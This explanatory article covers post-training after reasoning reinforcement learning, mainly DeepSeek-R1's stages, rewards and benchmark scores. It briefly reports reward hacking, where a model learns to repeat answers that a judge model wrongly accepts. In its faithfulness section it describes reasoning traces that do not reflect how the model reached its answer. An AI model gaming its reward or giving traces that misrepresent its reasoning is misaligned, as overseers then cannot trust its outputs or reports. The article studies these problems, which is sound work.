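# Alignment Stages Added After Reasoning Reinforcement Learning in Open Models

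## Reasoning reinforcement learning and the training stages around it

Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and code. The model writes out its working, gives an answer, and receives a reward if the answer is right. In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method alone to a model straight after pretraining and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). But the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed Chinese and English in its working and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

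Developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) therefore add other training before and after reasoning RL, meant to make the model write readably, follow instructions, and be helpful and safe. Several publish scores for the intermediate versions, so outsiders can try to work out what each stage did.

### The basic methods

A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on requests paired with example responses,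 which it learns to reproduce.

Unlike SFT, training a reward model only requires someone to recognise a good response, not write one. Trainers collect pairs of responses, have people or a judge model (a language model that grades responses) pick the better one, and train the reward model to give each response a single score that predicts those choices. Reinforcement learning against this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when a judge model supplied the preferences.

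Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a scorer. Developers generate many responses to each request (ten to thirty or more, according to Lambert), keep the ones that pass, and fine-tune on those. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own response and a stronger or more specialised teacher model rates every token, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

Reasoning RL replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, a score from a rule or a test. For example, when the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it receives 1 if a program finds 77 in the answer box and 0 otherwise. For code, the checking program runs a set of tests.

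### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and in modified forms behind many later models, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model samples a group of G answers, and the program gives them rewards r_1 to r_G. Each answer then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

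Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage.

If two of four answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. (Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, which gives ±0.87.) If only one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct answer therefore counts for more when it is rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert describes a common precaution in *Lecture 5* of his course on the subject. Before training, developers remove problems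 that the model solves nearly always or nearly never, and keep those with a pass rate of roughly 20 to 80%.

Clipping and a KL penalty limit each update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far at once, and the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Older RLHF systems mostly used PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems at every step and trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

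### Why a final-answer reward is indifferent to everything else

If one of the two correct answers sets out its steps in plain English, and the other switches between two languages and insults the reader before reaching the same number, both still have a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. Apart from an adjustment for length, training reinforces the insult as strongly as the clearest sentence in the other answer. Training could favor clarity only indirectly, if clear working were more often correct. It can't favor tact or safety even indirectly, because a problem about prime numbers gives the model no occasion to show either.

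DeepSeek added a format reward for R1-Zero and gave it the same weight as the reward for correctness. The format reward checked that the model put its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while thinking) between two tags, but did not restrict what the trace contained.

Reasoning reinforcement learning can change behavior that the reward does not target, because the same weights produce all of a model's output. An update that improves algebra can also alter how the model writes a letter of condolence. The KL penalty is meant to limit such changes by keeping the model close to a reference copy, but it constrained R1-Zero only weakly. Guo and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. Lambert notes that training runs on mathematics usually drop the penalty altogether.

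Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for one thing can also change its language in other ways. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model under a length penalty. The model learned to save tokens by choosing the shorter construction where English allows two for the same meaning, even when this made its language less like a human's. Because a length penalty is a different reward from correctness, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure the effect of reasoning RL.

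Reasoning models' failure to follow instructions is clearest in the trace itself. *ReasonIF* (2025), from researchers at Together AI and Stanford, tested open reasoning models on instructions about the trace, such as which language to think in or how long to think. Even the best model complied in fewer than a quarter of its traces, and compliance fell further on harder problems. The models tested included DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through the further training that R1-Zero lacked.

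### Three kinds of fault

After reasoning RL, a model may lack a behaviour because no training stage taught it or because the RL eroded it, or it may behave soundly but give its output in an unusable format. These problems can look alike from outside, but they need different fixes.

R1-Zero writes poorly largely because it was never trained to write well. DeepSeek took it straight from pretraining to RL on reasoning problems, with no SFT, so it had never learned a polished assistant style that RL could erode. The remedy is to add writing, conversation and general questions to the training.

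The evidence for an actual loss of instruction following comes from models that began with some ability to follow instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Qwen-2.5-Math models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. Both methods improved reasoning but not instruction following, which the researchers concluded the training had weakened. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tension and reports that a further round of RL, with a reward built from the model's own internal signals, improved instruction following while reasoning held steady. So the loss, where it occurs, seems repairable.

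However, a drop in instruction following may not mean that the model has lost the ability. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that writing out a reasoning trace before answering can itself make a model follow instructions less accurately. If the model follows instructions again when the trace is switched off, it still has the ability. One remedy the paper tested was a classifier that decides when the model should reason.

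Formatting faults are the easiest to fix. R1-Zero could solve a hard problem in its reasoning trace and then give the reader only the final answer, because it lacked the habit of writing up its solution. A few thousand clearly written examples can do much to instill that habit.

To tell whether a model lost an ability during RL or was never trained in it, we need a score from before RL began. DeepSeek's table of scores by stage starts with R1-Zero, which had already gone through RL, so the table alone cannot show which happened.

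### What the common benchmarks measure

Five tests recur in the published comparisons. The table's last column gives the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model. Lambert takes these figures from the Allen Institute for AI's work on its Olmo 3 models.

| Benchmark | Task | Who or what marks it | Noise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow explicit instructions about the response | A program | 0.88 |
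| AlpacaEval | Answer open-ended requests | A judge model | 1.24 (version 3) |
| Arena-Hard | Answer harder open-ended requests | A judge model | No figure |
| AIME | Solve competition mathematics problems | A match with the known number | 0.54, averaging 32 attempts |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming problems | Test cases | 0.29, averaging 10 attempts |

IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as including a keyword, replying in a given language or using JSON (*Got Compute, but No Data*, 2025). Its strictest score, prompt-level strict accuracy, counts a prompt only if the response follows every instruction in it, though a dull or false response can still pass (*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, 2023).

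AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are preference benchmarks, which come closer to measuring what users care about, but their scores depend on the judge's preferences. Judges favor longer answers, which AlpacaEval now corrects for. Developers may also train on much the same preferences that the benchmark rewards. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on comparisons that its own DeepSeek-V3 made using Arena-Hard's prompt format. A high Arena-Hard score for R1 therefore partly measures how well the model learned to satisfy that kind of judge.

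The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has only 30 problems a year across its two papers, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. Careful developers therefore average scores over many attempts. LiveCodeBench uses dated problems, so testers can choose a recent window. DeepSeek used August 2024 to January 2025.

### How to read a stage-by-stage comparison

A stage-by-stage comparison lists the scores of successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from one pipeline. DeepSeek's IFEval scores for R1 are an example. R1-Zero scored 46.6. The checkpoint after cold-start SFT, a short fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, scored 71.7. Reasoning RL raised the score to 72.0, a second SFT stage raised it to 78.1, and the final RL stage raised it to 83.3.

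Subtracting each score from the next gives a difference of 0.3 after reasoning RL, which is within the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.88 per score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a gap of less than roughly 2.5 points should not be interpreted. The other gaps are well above that threshold, at least if DeepSeek's tests were about as noisy as those on Olmo 3.

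But the first subtraction does not measure the effect of a training step. DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and the cold-start checkpoint from the base model, and in R1's pipeline cold-start SFT comes before reasoning RL. The cold-start checkpoint had therefore had no reasoning RL when it scored 59.0 on AIME, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero, so the 19-point gap does not show that fine-tuning reduced mathematical skill.

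The cold-start SFT stage early in DeepSeek-R1's training used cleaned-up outputs from an earlier model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek had R1-Zero generate several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3 then refined them, with human annotators supplying and checking the style.

Even when one checkpoint descends from another, several things change at once. R1's final stage raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6. That stage ran for 1,700 steps, lowered the sampling temperature (the randomness of the model's choices) from 1.0 to 0.7, and added general requests scored by reward models in the last 400 steps. Most of the rise might come from the reward models, the new requests or the additional training. Guo and colleagues mark which differences in their table are statistically significant, but significance shows only that two checkpoints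 differ, not why. Hardly anyone can afford a controlled experiment at this scale. It would start two runs from the same checkpoint, change one ingredient, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds, since Lambert warns that the seed alone can have a meaningful effect on the final model.

When a stage targets preferences, and preference scores rise by 25 points while mathematics scores barely change, the stage as a whole very probably caused the rise. Attributing the rise to any single component of the stage requires separate evidence.

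### From three steps to many specialists

The standard recipe of 2022 had no reasoning RL. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran RL against it on 31,000 more. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) repeated this cycle over several rounds, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds without RL in the usual sense. Each round used a reward model only to filter responses for SFT, which was followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model.

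Open recipes first used RL with verifiable rewards as the last training stage. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a small RL run on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Two months later, R1 made that kind of RL the main part of its post-training. Its pipeline alternates between SFT and RL, starting with cold-start SFT and reasoning RL, followed by a second SFT stage on about 800,000 samples (three quarters of them reasoning) and a final RL stage on mixed requests. Preference training, which was central to InstructGPT, was limited to the last few hundred steps. R1's RL still took only about 5% as much computing time as the base model's pretraining, by Lambert's figures.

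As developers added more domains, a single RL run became harder to manage. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a discussion between Lambert and a former colleague, gives two reasons for training separate specialists instead. Mixing mathematics, code and agentic tasks (long jobs with tools) in one run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others, and different teams can build specialists in parallel. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from the turn of 2026, set the pattern of training a specialist for each domain, then using these specialists as teachers for one student through on-policy distillation. DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten teachers, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses nine.

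Developers have not settled on one way to arrange these stages. Zhipu AI trains GLM-5 with reasoning, agentic and general RL in sequence and adds distillation. For MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, specialists are merged by ordinary SFT on their traces, followed by one more round of RL. Specialist recipes are also harder for outsiders to analyze because their stages run in parallel, which leaves no single series of checkpoints whose scores can be subtracted to estimate each stage's effect.

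## DeepSeek-R1: making the reasoning readable

DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero's training because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero was good at mathematics but hard to use. It mixed languages, left its answers unexplained, and scored only 46.6 on IFEval and 24.7 on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 86.1 and 70.0.

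The base model scored 58.6 on IFEval, 12 points higher than R1-Zero, according to a separate table in *DeepSeek-R1* (the stage-by-stage table has no score from before RL). So R1-Zero seems to follow instructions poorly both because it wasn't trained as an assistant and because RL made it worse. Some of the drop may be due to format, since RL had taught R1-Zero to write a long reasoning trace before every answer.

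### Why R1-Zero mixed languages

DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. That explains which languages appear, but not why RL would encourage switching between them.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. In checkpoints from the RL training of Tina-Open-RS1, mixed-language answers tended to be correct more often than other answers to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them. The researchers also counted language switches in two other models' answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, posed in Chinese and English. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had been through SFT and RLHF, switched language in 8.8% of its answers to Chinese prompts, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, did so in 77.4%. Both models almost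 never switched when prompted in English.

Some of the benefit of mixing languages comes from words that are shorter or clearer in one language. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. When the researchers blocked English tokens, so that QwQ-32B-Preview had to answer Chinese prompts entirely in Chinese, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model had also learned to rely on the blocked tokens, so a model trained from the start to stay in one language might lose less accuracy.

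Outside tests suggest that R1-Zero's reasoning was sometimes more readable than DeepSeek's description implies. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reported "little to no evidence of incoherence" when R1-Zero attempted the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles. R1-Zero solved 14% of them and the finished R1 solved 15.8%, but R1-Zero used almost twice as many tokens.

Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its answers to Chinese prompts, compared with 27.1% for R1. They suspect this is because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. DeepSeek avoided greedy decoding in its own tests because it caused repetition and made scores vary between checkpoints. But in the same data, R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text in the wrong language, 0.82% of tokens compared with 0.38% for R1. R1-Zero seems to have switched less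 often than R1 but for longer each time. This is roughly what one would expect, because DeepSeek trained R1 to reduce the share of foreign words, not the number of switches.

### The cold-start data

DeepSeek started its repair with cold-start SFT, for which it needed long worked solutions that people could read. R1-Zero supplied the raw material, and DeepSeek processed it as follows:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of varied reasoning problems. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which is high enough to make the solutions differ.
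2. Programs discarded solutions with a wrong final answer. For mathematics they used SymPy, an algebra library that can recognize two expressions as equal even when they look different. Other rules removed repetitive text and text that mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote reasoning traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. A language model received these before-and-after pairs as examples and rewrote further traces in the same way.
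5. Annotators checked the rewritten traces for quality and consistency.

DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3 to translate any trace that still mixed languages into the language of the question. V3 then wrote a clean solution to follow each trace, because R1-Zero had supplied only a final answer. DeepSeek instructed V3 to show the key steps and not to add any that were missing from the trace.

DeepSeek gathered 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The sites' test cases were not public, so an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek removed any test that a known correct solution failed, then chose tests that caught faulty solutions. For trivial sums such as 1 + 1, V3 wrote short example answers to keep responses concise.

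The annotators wanted each trace to be written in the first person, and to start by understanding the problem before reasoning in detail, reflecting on and checking the work along the way. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive for readable, first-person reasoning as "primarily product-driven", since users find it more intuitive and engaging. DeepSeek does not argue that writing "I" improves the mathematics, and it allows that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human habits of thought would limit. It also warns that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and says that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects its engineers' choices and does not show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports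 that the company toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model after comments from peer reviewers.

Other researchers have since used a simpler version of the method. *R3S* (2026), a project on multilingual reasoning, used it to get a small model distilled from R1 to reason in languages other than English. The researchers had a larger model answer English questions in the target language, then fine-tuned the small model on the answers that were correct and in the right language. They skipped this step for two Qwen3 models, which could already write well enough in those languages.

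### The language-consistency reward

Cold-start SFT gives the model a readable style, but the reasoning RL that follows could wear it away again, especially if mixed-language answers are more often correct. DeepSeek therefore added another reward during RL:

language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace

It added this number directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose the question is in English and the model samples four answers, two correct and two wrong. All four have the right format, so their format rewards are equal and cancel out. Answer B is correct, but 30% of its reasoning is in Chinese.

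| Answer | Correctness reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1 | +1.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.97 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.97 |

Training still reinforces B, but only about half as strongly as A. Correctness has more influence than language in this group, since a correct answer would have to be entirely in Chinese for its total reward to fall to that of a wrong answer in English.

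When all four answers are correct, a reward for correctness alone gives the model nothing to learn from. With the language reward added, if one of the four mixes languages, it gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each, so training discourages that answer even though it is correct. Problems that the model always solves thus become training in language consistency. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same whether 30% or 3% of the words in the mixed answer are Chinese.

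The reward counts words and does not measure clarity, so a rambling or repetitive trace still gets the maximum score if it stays in one language.

DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that uses the same cold-start data and also mixes languages during RL. The model's language consistency gradually worsened during RL without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left performance about the same on the mathematics benchmark and slightly lowered it on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted that loss to make the reasoning more readable.

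This is one of the few controlled comparisons in the R1 work, and it is good evidence that cold-start data alone does not keep a model in one language. It is weaker evidence that discouraging language mixing reduces accuracy, although Li and colleagues cite it for that claim. The drop in accuracy was small and appeared on only one of the two benchmarks. The test model also had 7 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1, so the drop at full size could be larger or smaller.

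The reward did not fully solve the problem in R1 either. When DeepSeek sampled from the model after this RL stage to make data for the next stage, the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", and DeepSeek had to filter out traces with mixed languages. The finished R1 may also reason and reply in English when the user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

### What the two stages changed

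Dev1 is DeepSeek's checkpoint after cold-start SFT, and Dev2 is its checkpoint after reasoning RL with the language reward. The table compares both with R1-Zero. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
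| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 |

Dev1 scores about 25 points higher than R1-Zero on both IFEval and AlpacaEval, but 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek calls the lower AIME score a partial degradation and attributes it to the small cold-start dataset. But Dev1 was trained from the base model, not R1-Zero, so the fairer comparison is with the base model's AIME score of 15.6%. Training on a few thousand cleaned-up solutions raised that score to 59.0% without any RL on Dev1 itself, although the solutions came from R1-Zero, which had been trained with a great deal of RL.

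In programming, Dev1 beats R1-Zero by 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench, which does not fit the idea of a trade-off between readability and reasoning. Most of the gain comes from medium problems, where the score rises from 58.8 to 73.3, and hard ones, where it rises from 17.1 to 23.2. DeepSeek does not explain why the cold-start data helped so much more with code than with mathematics. One possibility is that R1-Zero sometimes found a workable method but presented its program badly.

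The testing method helps explain how worked solutions to reasoning problems could double a score for open-ended requests. The judge model for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard received only the text after the reasoning trace. If R1-Zero handled these requests as it handled mathematics, the judge received little more than a bare answer. Dev1 had learned to write a proper solution after its trace, which gave the judge more to evaluate. The gain therefore reflects changes in the final answer and does not show whether the trace became easier to read. None of the benchmarks in the table measures the readability of the trace, which was the original complaint.

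The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is easier to interpret, because Dev2 does descend from Dev1. Reasoning RL raised AIME by 15 points and CNMO by almost 16, and it improved both programming scores. IFEval barely changed. Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2, but AlpacaEval, which measures much the same quality with the same judge model, rose by 5.7 points. The fall on Arena-Hard is therefore weak evidence that RL on problems with checkable answers made the model slightly less helpful. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning RL had limited influence on preference benchmarks, which seems fair.

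Dev2 still trails R1-Zero by 4 points on AIME and by 14 on CNMO. Making the reasoning readable could have caused this gap, but so could differences in training. R1-Zero used about 101,000 GPU-hours, while all of R1's training used about 41,000. DeepSeek also let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per answer from step 8,200 onward, and its performance jumped at that point. The limit in R1's first RL stage stayed at 32,768.

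DeepSeek was more optimistic in the first version of the R1 report, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes. There, DeepSeek justified cold-start data partly by "better performance against DeepSeek-R1-Zero". The later AIME scores seem to contradict this, but the R1-Zero score that ARC Prize quoted in January 2025 was 71%, not 77.9%. Dev2's 74.0 would have beaten the older score, so the claim may have been reasonable until DeepSeek published the higher one.

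### Whether a readable trace is a faithful one

A user who reads R1's trace may assume that it shows how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on. A faithful trace isn't necessarily valid, since it can include mistakes the model made in its reasoning. A flawless derivation can also be unfaithful if it played no part in producing the answer.

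DeepSeek's method gives some reason for doubt, because people and models rewrote the cold-start traces to sound natural. Dev1 therefore learned to imitate prose that R1-Zero had not used to solve the problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) cautions that R1's humanlike patterns may owe much to this kind of curation. It also reports that R1 often rechecks a step just after declaring itself confident about it. In one example, a robe needs two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. R1 quickly reaches the correct total of three, then reconsiders the meaning of "half that much" several times before declaring itself confident. The paper concludes that this repeated checking does not show that the model faithfully monitors its own progress.

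The reward does not guarantee faithfulness either. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, points out that a correct answer earns credit for every token before it, including tangents and dead ends. He therefore doubts that the tokens correspond to a step-by-step solution, even when producing them clearly helps the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes the related point that a trace can help a model reach a correct answer without being a valid derivation of it.

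A rewritten trace can still be faithful. Dev1 writes its trace before its answer, so it can use the trace to reach the answer, regardless of who devised the style. Reasoning RL then reinforces traces that lead to correct answers, which encourages the model to depend on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier findings that traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. If this holds for R1, its trace should be more trustworthy on a hard olympiad problem than on the robe problem.

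Direct tests of faithfulness give mixed results. One method puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which R1 and two other reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that work tested only one kind of hint on one benchmark. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) instead used a model's internal state to estimate when it had settled on an answer. Across nine open models, the most common mismatch was a trace that continued reasoning after the model had settled. Comparisons between Qwen2.5 models and their DeepSeek-R1 counterparts showed that reasoning training could change the type of unfaithfulness while changing overall agreement between trace and internal state only modestly. Those models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the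 result may not apply to R1 itself.

None of this isolates the effect of making the trace readable. That would require running the same faithfulness tests on two models with equal amounts of reasoning RL, one started from R1-Zero's raw traces and the other from the rewritten ones. DeepSeek released both R1-Zero and R1, which allows a rougher comparison, but R1 went through two more training stages after Dev2, and those could explain any difference in faithfulness.

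## DeepSeek-R1: the second fine-tuning and the final preference training

After reasoning RL, DeepSeek had a checkpoint, Dev2, that could solve hard problems while mostly keeping to one language, but it had little training in other tasks. It trailed DeepSeek-V3 by 12 points on Arena-Hard and by 14 on AlpacaEval. A second round of SFT, on about 800,000 examples, then produced Dev3, and a final round of RL produced R1.

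DeepSeek's first report on R1, in January 2025, only outlined these stages. The company added technical details in response to peer review at *Nature*, Scientific American reported. In the revised version, DeepSeek explains how it built its reward models and describes a problem with one of them.

### What the 800,000 examples contain

DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate the reasoning examples. It sampled several responses to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and discarded any whose traces mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples.

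Rules can't grade some of these problems, so DeepSeek gave V3 the question, a reference answer and Dev2's answer, and asked it for an explanation and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. DeepSeek found this kind of judging fairly resistant to reward hacking when the right answer is short and well defined, but less suitable for long or open-ended writing. A wrong verdict also does less harm here than in RL. It lets one bad example into the data, whereas a model in RL can find an answer that the judge wrongly accepts and learn to repeat it.

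The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, role-play, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek also added software engineering tasks to R1's data, such as repairing programs and building web pages. Some of the 200,000 examples came from the data used to fine-tune V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the responses for that part of the V3 data, and human annotators checked them. V3's reasoning examples, in turn, came from specialist models that DeepSeek had trained partly on the output of an internal R1 model.

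A factual question or a request for a story doesn't come with a reasoning trace, so DeepSeek had V3 write one for some of these tasks. A simple "hello" got none. DeepSeek set three rules for the style:

- Paragraphs should be short.
- The tone should be conversational, without headings, bullet points or other technical formatting.
- The trace should begin with the user: who they are, what situation they are in, and what they need, including needs they haven't stated.

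In one published example, the user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". Before writing the poem, the model uses its trace to identify the required ending, choose an underwater theme and a simple rhyme scheme, and plan two stanzas. Human annotators checked the model's output for accuracy. DeepSeek reports that traces like this help the model interpret requests more precisely by bringing out format constraints and the user's intentions, but it gives no separate scores for this effect.

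*DeepSeek-R1* includes a count of the examples by domain. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

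The fine-tuning mix is roughly three quarters reasoning and one quarter general by number of examples, as Lambert describes it, but general requests supply only about 6% of the tokens because reasoning traces are so long. SFT trains a model to predict tokens, so unless DeepSeek gave the general examples extra weight, they had much less influence on Dev3 than their share of the examples suggests.

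Nearly all the examples consist of one request and one response. DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. IFEval, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard wouldn't reveal such a weakness, because they also mostly test single responses.

Making the data was cheap. It took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000, compared with 41,000 GPU-hours for training R1.

### Starting again from the base model

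R1's second SFT started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath both V3 and R1, rather than continuing from Dev2. Marjanović and colleagues report this, and the training settings in *DeepSeek-R1* list V3-Base as the starting point for both SFT stages. The January 2025 report also describes retraining V3-Base on the new data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes each of the two RL stages as starting from the checkpoint before it.

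So Dev3 had none of the weight changes that RL had made to Dev2. It learned to reason by imitating Dev2's written solutions, much as Dev1 had learned from R1-Zero's. DeepSeek trained it for two to three passes over the data, at a starting learning rate ten times the one the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives for V3's SFT on the same base model.

Dev3 scored 78.1 on AIME, 4 points more than Dev2, and 64.6 on LiveCodeBench, about 1 point more. Dev3 could outperform the model it imitated because rejection sampling had removed Dev2's failures from the training data. If Dev2 solved a problem in 4 attempts out of 16, Dev3 trained on some or all of the 4 successes and none of the 12 failures. Dev3 also trained on the V3-judged problems that Dev2's RL had left out.

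DeepSeek's small distilled models provide stronger evidence that reasoning skill can travel as text. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no RL at all. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6 on AIME and 57.2 on LiveCodeBench. When DeepSeek instead ran more than 10,000 steps of reasoning RL on a Qwen base model of that size, the result scored 47.0 and 40.2. (The distilled models carry R1's name, but Dev2 wrote their reasoning examples, and they never went through R1's final preference training.)

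DeepSeek doesn't explain why it started over from a fresh base model. One likely reason is that Dev2's output was sometimes chaotic, and training it further would have meant correcting those problems. The base model didn't have them, and the filters kept most of them out of the data. But anything Dev2 had learned that didn't appear in the chosen examples was lost.

At least one later project has copied the step. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world, used its RL-trained version to write about a million long reasoning examples, then retrained from the clean pretraining checkpoint. The project kept answers that passed the same checks as in RL, and favoured questions on which the model's repeated answers agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely. The paper's stated reason for the step is that RL is an expensive way to scale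 up reasoning.

DeepSeek trained Dev2 and Dev3 separately from the same base model, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of giving Dev2 more training. It does show whether the written solutions preserved Dev2's reasoning skill, and roughly how training on a broader set of examples compares with training on a narrower one.

### The two reward models

DeepSeek trained two reward models for the final RL stage, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to score responses to requests with no correct answer.

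To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek collected requests with two candidate responses each and had V3 choose between them using the judging instructions from Arena-Hard. Under these instructions, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares both responses with it and corrects any mistakes. The judge also considers whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise, whether it is creative where that matters, and whether it leaves out anything important. It then gives one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

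Judge models can be biased towards whichever response comes first, so DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and averaged the results. It kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward length. This left 66,000 pairs.

The helpfulness model shares R1's architecture but has an added output that gives each response a single score, s. DeepSeek trained it with a pairwise loss. In the usual version, the gap between two scores predicts which response the judge prefers:

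P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge will choose A. Only the difference between scores is meaningful. A response that scores 4 isn't necessarily good, and it could be the worst of a strong group.

Keeping only pairs with a clear winner gives cleaner data, but it leaves the reward model with little training on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality. Such pairs become more common as RL improves the model being scored.

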